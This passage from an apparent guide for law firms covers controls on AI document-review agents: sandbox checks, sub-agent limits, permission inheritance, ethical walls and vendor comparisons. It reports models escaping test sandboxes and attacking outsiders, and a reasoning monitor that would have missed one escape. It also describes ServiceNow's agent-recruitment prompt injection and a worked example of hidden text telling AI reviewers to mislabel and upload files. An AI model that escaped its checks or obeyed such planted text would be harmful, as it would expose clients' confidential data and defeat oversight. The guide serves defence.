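Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify the isolation before every evaluation. It has also asked them to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close human supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it gets out. A law firm shouldn't try this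 on a vendor's live service, but it can ask whether the vendor does it.

A firm can do a simpler check itself. It should first list what the sandbox is allowed to reach, which in the bonus case is the model vendor's service and the folder of copied emails. A technician then runs a short script inside the sandbox that tries to reach things the sandbox should block, such as a public website, a file-sharing service and another client's folder. The script should use a dummy file with no client information. It should also try one permitted connection, because if that fails too, the script may be broken. Asking the agent whether it has internet access is no substitute, since it may just repeat what is in its prompt.

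Watching the agent during a trial isn't enough either. Irregular reports that its incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. If a firm's sandbox had an open connection that an agent used in one job out of 10,000, a trial of 100 jobs would have about a 1 percent chance of revealing it. A script that tried the connection would find it immediately.

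The firm should repeat the check after every change to the software, the allowlist or the connected services. Vendors can change a cloud sandbox without telling customers, so the check should also run on a schedule, and ideally before each new matter. Irregular, which had checked its fictional company name but missed the real website, now recommends rechecking names before each run because people constantly register new ones.

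If a forbidden connection succeeds, software should stop the job and alert a named person with the authority to keep it stopped. For its own tests, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks suspected escape attempts before they happen, ends the task and alerts a human. A document-review sandbox can use a much simpler rule, because any connection to an address that isn't on the approved list is forbidden.

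Somebody also has to read the logs. Irregular found this hard because its logs were full of attacks that were part of the tests. A law firm has an easier job, since its agent should produce very little network traffic and even a blocked connection attempt deserves an explanation. Whoever reads the logs should check the recorded connections rather than rely on the agent's account of them. Anthropic found that a monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it would have concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated.

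The January incident is a useful benchmark for how long to keep logs. Anthropic found it about seven months later, so a firm that deleted its logs after 90 days could not have done the same.

### Suppliers' suppliers

These incidents are weak evidence of how often a legal agent will misbehave. The models were trying to hack and had reduced safeguards, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. ComplexDiscovery, which covers the business of electronic discovery, says the lessons apply most directly to tools with similar capabilities and access, and not necessarily to every document-review platform.

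The supply chain is a closer parallel. ComplexDiscovery links Irregular's environments to incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was a separate matter. A single product at a law firm may also depend on several companies. The platform in the bonus case might rent its model from one company and its servers from another, and send error reports to a third.

Model Rule 5.3 requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that nonlawyer help meets their professional obligations. Martin argues that this duty "does not stop at the company whose contract you signed", so lawyers should also question their "vendors' vendors". The rule doesn't mention subcontractors, but his reading fits its purpose, since a leak at a subcontractor harms the client just as much. Under comment 3 to the rule, what counts as reasonable effort depends on circumstances such as the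 provider's experience and reputation, the nature of the service and the terms protecting client information.

A law firm usually has no contract with its vendor's subcontractors and no right to inspect them, so it has to work through the vendor. Its contract with the vendor can require the vendor to name every company that handles client information, give notice before adding another, and impose the same security terms on each. The firm can also ask who tests the isolation, when they last tested it and what they tried. A small firm may not be able to negotiate these terms, but it can still ask the questions and choose another product if the answers are poor.

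A list of companies that handle client data would probably have left out Irregular, which tested models and had no reason to receive law firms' files. Anthropic says its tests ran on infrastructure with no access to customer data, so the incidents didn't directly expose the files of law firms that use Claude. A law firm could more easily have been one of the outsiders that the models attacked, especially if its name resembled a fictional target's. Martin's advice on basic security, such as using two-factor authentication and requiring a login for every page, protects against that danger whether or not the firm uses AI.

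The affected organisations that hadn't noticed the intrusions depended on Anthropic to tell them. A law firm whose vendor has a leak may be in the same position, and it can't warn its clients until it knows. ABA Formal Opinion 483 requires lawyers to tell current clients about a breach that involves material confidential information. Martin recommends deciding in advance who declares an incident, which notification deadlines apply and whether the firm's insurance covers harm that starts in its own systems. Anthropic notified the organisations it could reach three days after identifying the first incidents. A firm could ask its vendor to agree to a similar deadline in the contract and to get the same promise from its own suppliers.

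## Agents that create or call other agents

An agent can pass a law firm's work to other agents, much as a vendor can pass it to subcontractors. It may create sub-agents or call agents the firm already runs, such as one that searches old matters. The firm then has to control several agents, though it may have approved only the first.

### Why systems create sub-agents

One reason to use sub-agents is speed. If an agent takes six seconds to read and label an email, it needs just over five hours for the 3,100 emails in the bonus case. Ten sub-agents working in parallel need about half an hour.

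Sub-agents also keep the first agent's input short. Summer Yue's agent lost her instruction to wait when software shortened its input, which had grown too long. OpenAI's *Subagents* warns that a conversation can become unreliable even when it fits within the model's limit, because search results and other intermediate output bury useful information. In the bonus case, each sub-agent could separately read 310 emails and return only its labels and a few notes.

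A sub-agent may not know what the lawyer told the first agent. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a sub-agent in Claude Code normally starts without the earlier conversation, and the model writes it a message summarising the task. Suppose the lawyer mentioned earlier that "Dana" in the emails is the company's own lawyer. If the message leaves this out, sub-agents may label Dana's advice as ordinary email. Most sub-agents also receive files of standing instructions, but two built-in types skip them to save time and money. A firm should put such facts in the standing instructions and check that its sub-agents receive them.

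A sub-agent's lack of context can also be useful. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends having an independent sub-agent check finished work, because familiarity with the work can hide mistakes. A law firm could have a sub-agent recheck every email labelled "not privileged" without seeing the first agent's reasons. This check is weaker than a second lawyer's opinion, since two agents running on the same model may miss the same errors.

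OpenAI's *Multi-agent* suggests using several agents for independent, bounded tasks and a single agent when each step depends on the one before. Agents can label emails independently, but most steps in writing a brief depend on earlier ones. A chronology involves both kinds of work, because agents can extract dates in parallel but one of them has to decide whether two emails describe the same meeting.

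### How one request becomes 156 agents

If each agent may create *b* others, and the system allows *d* layers below the first agent, one request can produce at most 1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ agents. If each agent creates five others, three layers produce a total of 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents, while one layer produces a total of six.

| Depth | Each agent creates 5 | Each agent creates 10 |
|---|---|---|
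| 1 | 6 | 11 |
| 2 | 31 | 111 |
| 3 | 156 | 1,111 |
| 5 | 3,906 | 111,111 |

The bottom layer always contains most of the agents, so removing it greatly reduces the total. In the tree of 156 agents, only 31 remain.

Every agent also has to read some background before it can start, and the firm pays for that reading. If the instructions and case summary come to 8,000 words, six agents read a total of 48,000 words before labelling any emails, and 156 agents read about 1.25 million.

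Agents rarely fill the whole tree, because they create others only when a task seems to call for them. But their number can grow very fast. Vaughan (2026), in *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation*, cites a public bug report about Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The user's log showed 632 concurrent session entries within one second. Over two days, the software created 248 sessions and used up a weekly allowance 20 to 50 times faster than a single agent would, even though the tasks were simple reviews. This is one user's report, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

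In one scenario from the six agencies' guidance, such growth starts when a small flaw in coordination makes agents replan repeatedly and hand one another ambiguous subtasks, until the traffic strains the system. A request such as "find anything that might help us" could have the same effect in a law firm, because no agent can tell when the task is finished.

### Limits on depth, number, time and spending

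A depth limit stops sub-agents from creating further layers of agents, but it doesn't limit how many sub-agents the first agent creates. An agent with a depth limit of one could still start 500 sub-agents.

A cap on the number of agents running at once prevents a sudden burst, but not a long series. If 20 agents may run at once and each takes five minutes, a job can use 240 in an hour. Only a cap on the total prevents this. A firm that builds its own system can count requests to create an agent and refuse any after, say, the tenth.

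Time limits can have a similar gap. If each sub-agent may run for 15 minutes, a replacement gets another 15. The firm should also set a deadline for the whole job, after which software stops every agent still running.

A spending limit works best when all the agents share it. Codex offers a shared limit for all the agents in a session, measured in tokens (small units of text, not access tokens). When the limit is reached, each agent may finish its current reply and then has to stop. Vaughan calculates that ten agents writing replies of 2,000 tokens could therefore exceed the limit by about 20,000 tokens.

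By default, the Codex budget counts each token the model writes as one token and each token it reads as a tenth of one. That suits programming, but a document-review agent mostly reads. With a limit of 500,000, it could read almost five million tokens if it wrote very little, so a law firm using this kind of budget should probably give reading more weight.

Codex also reminds its agents how much of the budget remains, but this reminder is only a written instruction. The forced stop enforces the limit. According to Vaughan (2026), a researcher named Khan catalogued incidents and concluded that most agent software treats spending limits as advisory. One recurring cause of overspending is an agent that keeps retrying a failed tool call.

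Any forced stop can leave work unfinished. If the budget runs out after 2,200 emails, the lawyer needs a list of the 900 still unlabelled, and ordinary software should produce it.

### Default limits in late 2026

Claude Code allows three layers of sub-agents by default and 20 running at once in a session, according to Anthropic. It has no limit on the total number. Restarting a finished sub-agent can push the number running above 20, and an intensive mode called ultracode is exempt from that cap. Claude decides when to delegate, based on the task and descriptions of the available sub-agents.

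Codex is stricter, with a default depth of one and a cap of six open agent threads, according to a June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Subagents*. *Subagents* warns that a higher depth can turn broad instructions into repeated delegation.

Codex is also supposed to create sub-agents only when the user asks for them. But Vaughan reports that the default mode applies this rule by telling the model, "Do not spawn sub-agents unless the user explicitly asks". A model can misread that instruction, or mistake a request hidden in a document for one from the user. The caps on depth and open threads don't depend on how the model interprets its instructions.

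OpenClaw, the agent that cleared Summer Yue's inbox, is much more permissive. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives a default depth of five, with up to five active children for each agent. Those limits would in principle permit the 3,906 agents in the table above. Another setting limits runs to eight at once, but it applies separately to each agent that creates others, so it doesn't cap the whole tree.

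OpenAI also sells multi-agent tools to developers, including those who build products for law firms. In July 2026, its Responses API, which lets programs use its models, had no fixed limit on the total number of sub-agents or how deeply they could be nested. By default, at most three could run at once across the whole tree. OpenAI wrote in October that its newer Agents API allows six by default.

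| Product and date | Layers below the first agent | Running at once |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, November | 3 | 20 per session |
| Codex, June | 1 | 6 open threads |
| OpenClaw, October | 5 | 5 active children per agent |
| OpenAI Responses API, July | No fixed limit | 3 across the tree |
| OpenAI Agents API, October | Not stated | 6, plus the coordinator |

Users can change most of these settings. In Claude Code, a firm can set the depth to one or block the tool that creates sub-agents. Agent teams and automated workflows are separate features with their own limits, which the firm also has to check. Developers using the Agents API can leave delegation switched off. OpenClaw's depth setting doesn't go below one, so a firm that wants no sub-agents would presumably have to block the tool that creates them.

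Claude Code and Codex are made for programmers, and a legal product built on the same models may have different limits. A law firm should ask its vendor how many levels of sub-agents the product allows, how many can run at once and in total, how long they can run, and how much they can spend. It should also ask whether software enforces each limit.

### How permissions spread

None of these limits controls what the agents can access, and six agents with access to every matter put clients at more risk than 156 agents with access to only one folder.

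Many products automatically pass an agent's permissions on to its sub-agents. In OpenAI's Agents API, sub-agents inherit the first agent's connections to outside tools and the credentials for those tools. They also share its files, because they use the same sandbox. If a lawyer used one session for two clients and gave each client's documents to a different sub-agent, both sub-agents could open both sets. The firm therefore needs a separate session and sandbox for each matter.

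A sub-agent can also have more access than the agent that created it. Claude Code lets users connect a sub-agent to an outside service that the main agent can't use, so the main agent doesn't have to read descriptions of tools it rarely needs. But a firm that checked only the main agent's connections would miss the sub-agent's additional access.

Approvals can also spread between agents. Claude Code shows the user permission requests from background sub-agents, and if the user grants one for the rest of the session, the grant also covers the main agent. A tired lawyer handling requests from ten sub-agents may well choose that option. OpenAI describes a related problem in Codex, where a new sub-agent receives the approval settings the user chose during the session, even if its own file specifies different ones. A firm therefore can't rely on a sub-agent's stricter settings when the main session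 is permissive.

In OpenClaw, an agent can have its own credentials, but shared ones remain available as a fallback, and no setting turns this off. A firm should therefore assume that even an agent meant to have narrower access can use any powerful credential in the shared set.

### A sub-agent that crosses an ethical wall

Suppose the sales manager's former lawyer is now defending a hospital in a different bonus dispute. The firm has barred her from the sales manager's case. Her drafting agent can read only the hospital's file, so its permissions look safe.

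The lawyer asks the drafting agent for an argument that the hospital's bonus was discretionary. The drafting agent calls the firm's precedent agent, which has its own account and can search all 4,000 matters because lawyers use it to find earlier work. The best match is the draft defence in the sales manager's case. The precedent agent removes the names and returns three paragraphs, which the drafting agent puts in the hospital's brief. The lawyer therefore reads part of the defence against the sales manager, her former client, without having asked for it.

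As in the earlier example of the research agent, every access check passed because the request didn't include the lawyer's identity. Limits on spawning agents wouldn't have helped either, since the job used only two agents and one layer of delegation.

The remedy is also the same, except that both agents have to pass on her identity and the matter she is working on. If the firm also limits the search to what the drafting agent may read, the precedent agent can search only the hospital's file, which is safe but defeats the purpose of looking for precedents.

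The firm could let the search cover every matter the lawyer may open, but this still moves one client's information into another client's work. A better source is a library of documents that someone has cleared for reuse after removing confidential details. The conflicts team must be able to withdraw a document from the library when it sets up a new ethical wall.

### Safe delegation

Delegation is safe with respect to access if it can never give a sub-agent permissions that its parent, the agent delegating the work, lacks. The sub-agent should receive only those of the parent's permissions that the subtask needs. If the review agent may read 3,100 emails and a subtask concerns 310 of them, the sub-agent gets access to only those 310. If the subtask also seems to need payroll records that the parent can't open, the sub-agent doesn't get them, and a person has to decide whether to widen the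 parent's access.

The same rule applies at every layer, so no agent in the tree can have a permission that the first one lacked, even if a model misjudges what a subtask needs or a hidden instruction leads it to request more. Ordinary software has to calculate the overlap and issue the credentials, because a parent agent that did this itself could ignore the rule. When the parent calls an existing agent, the software should limit that request to the overlap, even if the other agent can normally access more.

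Each grant also needs an expiry time no later than the parent's. If the firm stops the review agent at noon because of a conflict, its sub-agents should lose access at noon too. OpenClaw now has a command to stop all of an agent's descendants, but revoking their credentials is more reliable because it works even if one of the agents keeps running.

Finally, the software should record who gave which permissions to whom. For the bonus case, part of this chain might look as follows.

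| Given by | Given to | Permissions | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising lawyer | Review agent | Read 3,100 copied emails and write labels | 6 p.m. |
| Review agent | Sub-agent 4 | Read emails 931 to 1,240 and write their labels | 2 p.m. |

The six-agency guidance would similarly prohibit agents from "initiating unapproved delegation without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". Read literally, this might allow an unapproved delegation as long as it expires and leaves a record. A law firm should also require approval. Instead of approving each sub-agent, the lawyer can approve a rule in advance, such as one that allows ten sub-agents with read access to parts of one folder.

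### The ServiceNow finding

In November 2025, the security company AppOmni described a way to exploit agents that can find and call one another in Now Assist, the AI system of the work-tracking platform ServiceNow.

An attacker can hide an instruction in text that an agent with few permissions will read. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* reports that this agent could recruit a more powerful one to carry out the instruction. The attacker could then copy confidential data, change records or gain wider access. According to AppOmni, this was possible even with the platform's protection features switched on.

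Default settings caused the problem, including one that grouped agents into teams whose members could discover one another. Aaron Costello, who leads AppOmni's research on online business software, told The Hacker News (2025) that the finding was alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI". ServiceNow replied that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. That reply is partly reasonable, because agents have to find one another to cooperate, but the defaults still exposed customers who never chose them.

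AppOmni recommends requiring a person to supervise powerful agents, disabling the settings that let them act autonomously, and separating agents by duty. It also recommends monitoring, and it sells a monitoring product.

A law firm could easily create the same arrangement. Its intake agent might read emails from strangers, while another agent sends engagement letters with documents attached. If the intake agent can call the second one, a stranger's email may be able to make the firm send out a file. The firm should list which agents each agent may call and block all other calls. It should also test that the list is enforced at every layer, because in Claude Code a list of permitted sub-agent types restricts only the main agent, and such a list has no effect in a sub-agent's own definition.

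### Errors and missing records

An agent tends to treat another agent's report as fact. In the guidance's scenario of runaway replanning, some agents fail under the load and make up results, which later agents accept as true. Ordinary mistakes can spread the same way. If each of three agents passes on a date correctly 98 percent of the time, the date is correct after all three steps about 94 percent of the time (0.98³). In a chronology of 200 dates, about 12 would be wrong.

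The lawyer is unlikely to notice a sub-agent's mistake, because she mostly sees summaries. In OpenClaw, each agent sees only the reports of the agents directly below it, which it combines and passes up. After three layers, the first agent has a summary of summaries. The remedy is to attach evidence to each claim. A sub-agent that reports a meeting on 14 March should also return the number of the source email and the sentence that gives the date. Software can then confirm that the sentence exists, and the lawyer can read it.

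Missing work is harder to notice than wrong work. If one of ten sub-agents crashes, the final report may cover only 2,790 emails but read as if it covered them all. An experimental Codex feature avoids this by starting one sub-agent for each row of a spreadsheet, requiring each to report exactly once, and marking the row with an error if it doesn't. Firms can get much of the same protection by comparing the number of labels with the number of emails.

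Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with several agents and found that reports can also carry hidden instructions from a document to the next agent. Claude Code adds a header to each sub-agent's report stating that instructions inside it carry no authority from the user. It also scans the report for text that imitates Claude Code's own messages. Anthropic says the scan doesn't determine whether content is malicious and can't replace limits on what a sub-agent can reach.

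When something goes wrong, the firm has to find out which agent made the decision. Suppose a privileged email reaches the other side. One sub-agent labelled it, another checked a sample that didn't include it, and the agent that called them merged the results and moved the file. If the log records all three only as "review agent", the firm can't tell from it where the mistake occurred, and may struggle to show a court that it took reasonable steps to prevent the disclosure.

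OpenAI warns that the live stream of events from its Agents API isn't a full transcript and can omit messages between agents. The saved history of each sub-agent has more detail, and developers can use it to find which sub-agent ran a particular command. A law firm should save that history with the matter, alongside the chain of grants. The six agencies also recommend keeping agents from writing to the logs, so that a compromised agent can't erase the record of its actions.

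### Whether to ban delegation

A flat ban on sub-agents is easy to understand and, in some products, easy to enforce. It prevents agents from multiplying out of control and removes most of the problems with inherited permissions and lost records. For many legal tasks, the ban has little downside. If a lawyer won't check the agent's labels until the next morning, it makes no difference whether the agent finishes in half an hour or five hours.

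Relying on a single agent is a bigger drawback when the work is too large for it or a deal closes the same night. One agent reading three million emails at six seconds each would need almost seven months. It would also have to condense its working text repeatedly, and could lose an instruction each time.

A ban on sub-agents can even remove a safeguard. The six agencies recommend separating agents by function, with one coordinating, one reading and one acting. The reading agent can then handle the other side's documents without being able to send email. If the firm allows only one agent for the whole job, that agent needs the permissions for all three functions.

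Lawyers may also work around a ban on sub-agents by opening ten sessions and splitting the emails among them. Those sessions don't count toward any spawning limit, and nobody records how they are related.

For most document work, a firm can get the speed of multiple agents without letting a model decide how many to create. Ordinary software can divide a set of emails into ten batches, start one agent for each with access to that batch alone, and check that all ten report back. The firm can then block those agents from creating others. Work that can't be divided in advance, such as an open-ended investigation, may justify letting the first agent create sub-agents, but one layer should usually be enough. If an agent tries to add a second layer, a lawyer should probably define its task more narrowly.

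## One lawsuit worked through: setting the limits for a document-review agent

Permissions, sandboxes and limits on sub-agents can cover one another's gaps only if a firm sets them together. Suppose a hotel owner sues the builder of its new wing over cracked walls, and the builder hands over 20,000 documents. The builder blames its concrete supplier, which joins the lawsuit late and asks the hotel owner for every document in the set that concerns the concrete.

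The owner's law firm can't simply pass on the files, because some contain legal advice given to the owner. Two years earlier, a neighbour threatened to sue both companies over the excavation, and the owner shared its lawyers' advice with the builder under a common-interest agreement. Such an agreement lets parties on the same side of a dispute exchange advice without losing privilege, so the owner can generally still withhold that advice from the supplier.

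The agent proposes a label for each document (producible, privileged, irrelevant or unsure) and drafts a chronology of the construction. Suppose 12,000 documents should go to the supplier, 400 contain privileged advice and the rest are irrelevant.

The builder may also have included some of its own lawyers' advice by mistake. Model Rule 4.4(b) requires a lawyer who realises this to notify the sender promptly, and California's version also requires the lawyer to stop reading. The agent should label such documents "unsure", and the software should hide them from every agent until a lawyer decides what to do.

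### Settings for each step

At six seconds per document, ten agents can label the whole set in less than three and a half hours. The firm keeps email chains together but otherwise assigns the documents to ten batches at random, which makes tampering easier to spot.

| Step | Limit | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prepare copies | Permissions | A technician copies the files, and agents can't open the originals | No agent can alter the evidence |
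| | Sandbox | The program that extracts text runs offline in a disposable virtual machine | An opponent's file may attack the program that opens it |
| | Sub-agents | None | Copying needs no AI model |
| | Approval gate | A paralegal examines any file whose stored text differs from the visible page | The difference may be an attack, a scanning error or evidence |
| 2. Label documents and extract dates | Permissions | Each agent reads one batch and writes labels and dates for it | A manipulated agent can spoil only a tenth of the results |
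| | Sandbox | The agents' code has no network access, and the software that calls the model can use only the firm's own vendor account | Code has nowhere to send documents |
| | Sub-agents | Ordinary software starts ten agents, which can't create others | The firm knows every agent's access in advance |
| | Approval gate | A lawyer approves the labelling instructions, but not each label | Nobody would read 20,000 requests properly |
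| 3. Recheck labels | Permissions | New agents reread everything labelled producible or irrelevant, and may change a label only to "unsure" | A mistake can delay a document but can't release one |
| | Sandbox | A new sandbox, without notes from step 2 | Saved notes could carry a hidden instruction forward |
| | Sub-agents | Ten agents again, with newly shuffled batches | A hostile document can't affect all the same neighbours twice |
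| | Approval gate | A lawyer decides every "privileged" and "unsure" label | These labels need legal judgment, and there are few enough to read |
| 4. Draft the chronology | Permissions | One agent reads the dates and the producible documents, and writes one new file | Documents labelled privileged stay out of a chronology that an expert witness may read |
| | Sandbox | No network access or web search | Search terms would reveal what the lawyers are investigating |
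| | Sub-agents | None | One agent has to decide whether two emails describe the same meeting |
| | Approval gate | A lawyer checks each entry against its source | Software can confirm a quotation but not its meaning |
| 5. Send documents to the supplier | Permissions | Agents have none, and ordinary software assembles the files | An agent could pick the wrong file |
| | Sandbox | The firm closes all agent sessions first | No agent can change a label after the lawyer's decision |
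| | Sub-agents | None | No agent has work left to delegate |
| | Approval gate | After a final review, a named lawyer releases one list of files, identified by their hashes | The supplier receives exactly what the lawyer approved |

The permissions in the table are based on the task, not on the lawyer's own access. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential doesn't by itself establish which actions an agent is authorised to take.

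The approval in step 5 covers a single list. If someone adds a document afterwards, its hash isn't on the list, so the lawyer has to approve again. NVIDIA similarly warns that allowing an action once and then letting it run many times is not an adequate control.

None of these settings requires the firm to improve the AI model. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divides the work similarly. Developers keep working on defences against prompt injection, and organisations that deploy agents add sandboxes, least privilege and monitoring.

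The job also needs a time limit and a way to stop the agents early. Software could end each labelling session after five hours, and the firm should name two people who can revoke the agents' tokens before then. Once the supplier has its documents, the firm saves the logs to the matter file and deletes the sandboxes.

### A document with hidden instructions

Suppose batch 4 includes a subcontractor's 300-page report, and someone has added text to it telling AI reviewers to label everything about the foundations as producible and upload the batch to an outside address. If the instruction is in white text, the comparison in step 1 finds it and a paralegal sets the report aside. But if it is in ordinary black type on page 212, the comparison misses it because the stored text matches the visible page.

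The agent for batch 4 then reads the instruction. A current model will probably ignore it. If the model obeys, the upload fails because the agent has no tool for sending files and its code has no network access. The sandbox blocks the connection within seconds of the attempt, and the blocked connection also alerts the firm to the attack.

A more careful attacker would leave out the upload. The agent is allowed to write labels, so its permissions protect the other nine batches but not its own. Assigning documents to batches at random makes tampering easier to detect, because each batch should then contain about 40 of the set's 400 privileged documents. If the documents were independent of one another, 95 percent of batches would contain roughly 28 to 52, and keeping email chains together widens that range somewhat. A batch with only three privileged labels would stand out, but this check would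 miss an attack on one or two documents because a count of 38 is normal.

The recheck in step 3 provides another chance to catch the wrong labels. If the attack changed all 40 privileged labels in batch 4, reshuffling would send about 36 of those documents to agents that never see the instruction. These agents can change the wrong labels to "unsure", which sends the documents to a lawyer. The agent that rereads the report may also follow the instruction, but it can't label anything producible, so at worst it leaves the wrong labels in its own batch unchanged.

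Omissions are harder to catch. The instruction might be to leave a site inspection out of the extracted dates, and following it would not trigger a blocked connection or change a label. The agents in step 3 could extract the dates a second time, and software could compare the two lists. That works if another document mentions the inspection. If the report is the only source, the chronology will probably lack the inspection unless a lawyer already knows about it.

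### An honest mistake about a privileged memo

The hotel owner's in-house lawyer wrote a two-page memo on who would be liable if the foundations moved. A project manager pasted its text into an email to the builder, under the subject line "Foundations, next steps", but left out the lawyer's name and the word "privileged". The agent mistakes the memo for engineering advice and labels it producible.

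No permission or sandbox setting prevents this mistake, because the agent is allowed to read the email and write the label, and it contacts no outside address. The log shows one ordinary label among 20,000. The agent in step 3 may make the same mistake, especially if it runs on the same model. The agent in step 4 may then quote the memo in the chronology, because it can read everything labelled producible.

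Only human review can now stop the memo from being produced. Reading all 12,000 documents at a minute each would take 200 hours. Reading a random sample of 600 would take ten, but sampling is better for discovering that the instructions aren't working than for finding a specific document. Suppose the agents have wrongly labelled 20 privileged documents as producible, including the memo. A lawyer reading the sample would have about a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one of the 20 (1 − 0.95²⁰), but only a 5 percent chance of seeing the memo.

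A targeted search is much better at that. The owner can list every lawyer who advised on the neighbour's threat, and ordinary software can search for their names and email addresses. The software can also compare the producible documents with the advice in the owner's files, which would find the pasted text even if it doesn't name a lawyer. The lawyer then reads every match before releasing anything. Both searches might still miss a project manager's paraphrase, such as "we'd probably have to pay".

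A lawyer who skims the matches could also miss the memo. iManage's *Are Your Information Barriers AI-Ready?* gives a similar example, in which a lawyer approves an agent's e-signature package that contains the wrong document.

The firm can prepare for this failure by asking the court for an order under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(d) at the start of the case. The order can say that disclosing a document in the lawsuit doesn't waive privilege. Without that protection, the firm would have to prove under Rule 502(b) that its precautions were reasonable. With the order, the supplier would have to return the memo or set it aside, but its lawyers might already know what it contains.

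### What legal products document

A law firm will usually buy these controls rather than build them. Harvey, Legora, Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel Legal and Clio Work offer agents for legal work. iManage and NetDocuments store firms' documents and control what outside agents can retrieve. Nearly all public information about the limits these products place on agents comes from the vendors.

Most of these products give an agent the same access as its user. Harvey's *Long Horizon Agents*, a help page for an early version of its agents for long tasks, states that they "can only access and act on what you're authorized to use". Clio's *Your Legal AI Should Inherit Your Matter Permissions* and NetDocuments' *AI & MCP Integrations* describe similar rules. That access would be too broad in the hotel case, because the agent could also open the lawyer's other matters. Harvey argued in a March 2026 essay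 that the matter should be a hard security boundary, and advised firms to ask vendors whether access stops there or extends to everything the user may open. A firm can avoid the problem by giving the lawyer a second account that can open only the hotel matter.

CoCounsel has a separate workspace for each matter, but Thomson Reuters (2026) also promises that context is "preserved across matters and teams". A firm with ethical walls needs to know what that context includes. CoCounsel's document-review table takes up to 10,000 documents at a time, so the hotel set would need two tables.

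Several vendors connect their agents to existing ethical walls. Harvey (2026) announced in July that it copies wall policies from Intapp and blocks access when it can't confirm that a user is allowed in. *Supercharged AI for the practice of law* says Intapp will screen every document retrieval and agent action in Legora before it happens. Clio Work follows the matter permissions in Clio's practice management system, but the firm still has to set up its own walls.

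These walls may not protect copies. iManage warns that users of some AI tools can upload a walled document to a shared vault and then invite a colleague whom the wall excludes. iManage's *Governance is the ignition, not the handbrake* (2026) explains that once an AI tool has pulled in a document, that tool's own rules apply. NetDocuments advertises that "Security goes where your documents go", but acknowledges on the same page that the firm's contract with the AI vendor governs how the text is handled after delivery. Some matters are too sensitive for any AI tool, and in mid-2026 iManage was still developing a way to block AI by client or matter.

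| Product | Access | Ethical walls | Isolated execution | Sub-agent limits | Logs | Stopping a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey | Same as user | Copied from Intapp | Temporary sandbox | – | Exportable audit log | – |
| Legora | By role | Enforced by Intapp | – | – | Tool calls, file access and agent actions | – |
| CoCounsel | Workspace per matter | – | – | – | General promise of auditability | – |
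| Clio Work | User's matters | Firm sets matter permissions | – | – | AI events for 90 days | User can interrupt |
| iManage | Same as user | Enforced until content leaves | – | – | Agent activity in user reports | – |
| NetDocuments | Same as user | Checked at each request | – | – | Audit trail | Administrator can switch off connections |

A dash means the vendor's product and help pages on these features don't describe the control, though the vendor may still offer it. The sub-agent column is empty, even though Legora advertises specialist sub-agents that work in parallel. The promise of least privilege in Legora's *Security Measures* covers its employees, not its agents, but a buyer could misread it as covering agents too.

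Harvey has published the most about isolation. *Why we Built our own Cloud Agent Infrastructure* (Pereyra, 2026) explains that Harvey deletes each sandbox's disk when the task ends, because all its contracts with law firms forbid keeping client data. The post doesn't describe which outside addresses the sandbox can contact. Pereyra also reports cutting costs three- to fivefold by sending tasks to cheaper models when those models are good enough. For documents from an opponent, a firm should ask how well the cheaper model resists prompt injection, or use Harvey's option to choose the model.

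The approval gates in the table may also depend on users' habits. Harvey's help page for long tasks says users approve the plan before work starts, but its instructions make that approval optional. Clio says it requires human confirmation for actions that leave its platform or affect a client or matter, which is closer to the gate in step 5.

A firm should attend to its logs before a problem occurs. Clio's *Manage AI* describes a record of the past 90 days that names the user the AI acted for. A lawsuit can last years, so the firm should save those records regularly. iManage points out that most organisations don't separate an agent's activity from its user's, so they don't notice when the agent opens unusual files. SecurityBrief reports that iManage is adding agent activity to its user reports.

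Legora lists security certifications, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2. These involve outside audits, but the audits mainly cover how a company manages security and don't test whether an agent can cross an ethical wall. PromptArmor's attack on Vincent, which Clio now owns, is a rare outside test of a legal AI product. It found a flaw in how Vincent displayed answers, which none of the controls in the table would have fixed.

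### The MIT-led study of deployed agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a more systematic, independent study of general-purpose agents. It documents 30 widely used agents, using public information up to 31 December 2025. Lawyers may know it as an MIT study because MIT hosts the index and two of the nine researchers work there, but the lead author is at Cambridge.

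| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Documented way to pause or stop | 20 |
| No documented way to stop, despite running autonomously | 4 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a usage limit | 12 |
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 |
| Documented sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |

The researchers read documentation and tried some demonstrations, but did not test how the agents behaved. A control may exist even where they found no information about it. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 agents' developers offered substantive comments. They also excluded specialised products, including legal ones, so we can't tell from the counts how many legal agents lack a stop button.

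The study supports only the claim that four agents had no documented way to be stopped. Above the Law's *Autonomous AI In Law Firms* goes further, reporting that several had no straightforward way to stop once active. But the article gives good advice in recommending a control that stops one agent without shutting down everything else. Staufer and colleagues found that some business platforms only let users stop everything at once. In the hotel case, a lawyer who suspects a problem with batch 4 may hesitate to press a button that also halts every other agent in the firm.

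Staufer and colleagues warn that documentation covering only the underlying model can give buyers false assurance. This applies to legal products too. Thomson Reuters built CoCounsel on Anthropic's software for creating agents, and Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent in the study with information on all eight safety topics. But Thomson Reuters decides which tools CoCounsel has, which files it can open and what it records, so Anthropic's documentation can't cover those decisions.

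### What a solo practitioner can do

Suppose the hotel owner's lawyer works alone and the builder has sent 2,000 documents. She has no technician to build a sandbox or shuffle batches, but she can set most of the important limits herself.

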